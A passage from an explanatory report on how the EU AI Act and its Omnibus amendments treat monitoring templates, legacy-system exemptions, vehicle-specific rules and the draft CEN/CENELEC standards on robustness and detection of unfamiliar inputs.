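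The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That template could include a step for providers to measure again how well their systems detect unfamiliar inputs after retraining. Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply can remain exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model for robustness counts as a significant change.

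The road-sign classifier would probably fall outside both articles, because the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation. Under the Omnibus, such laws are expected to eventually adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include robustness but not the monitoring duty in Article 72.

Technical standards will determine much of what providers test. The standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are drafting them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers once the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a two-part draft on trustworthiness. The first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covers accuracy and robustness. The comment period for *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*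 (ISS, 2025), the Serbian version of the second part, closed in January 2026. No published standard for the Act seems to include a joint test of robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance measures, so it could support such a test without a change in the law.
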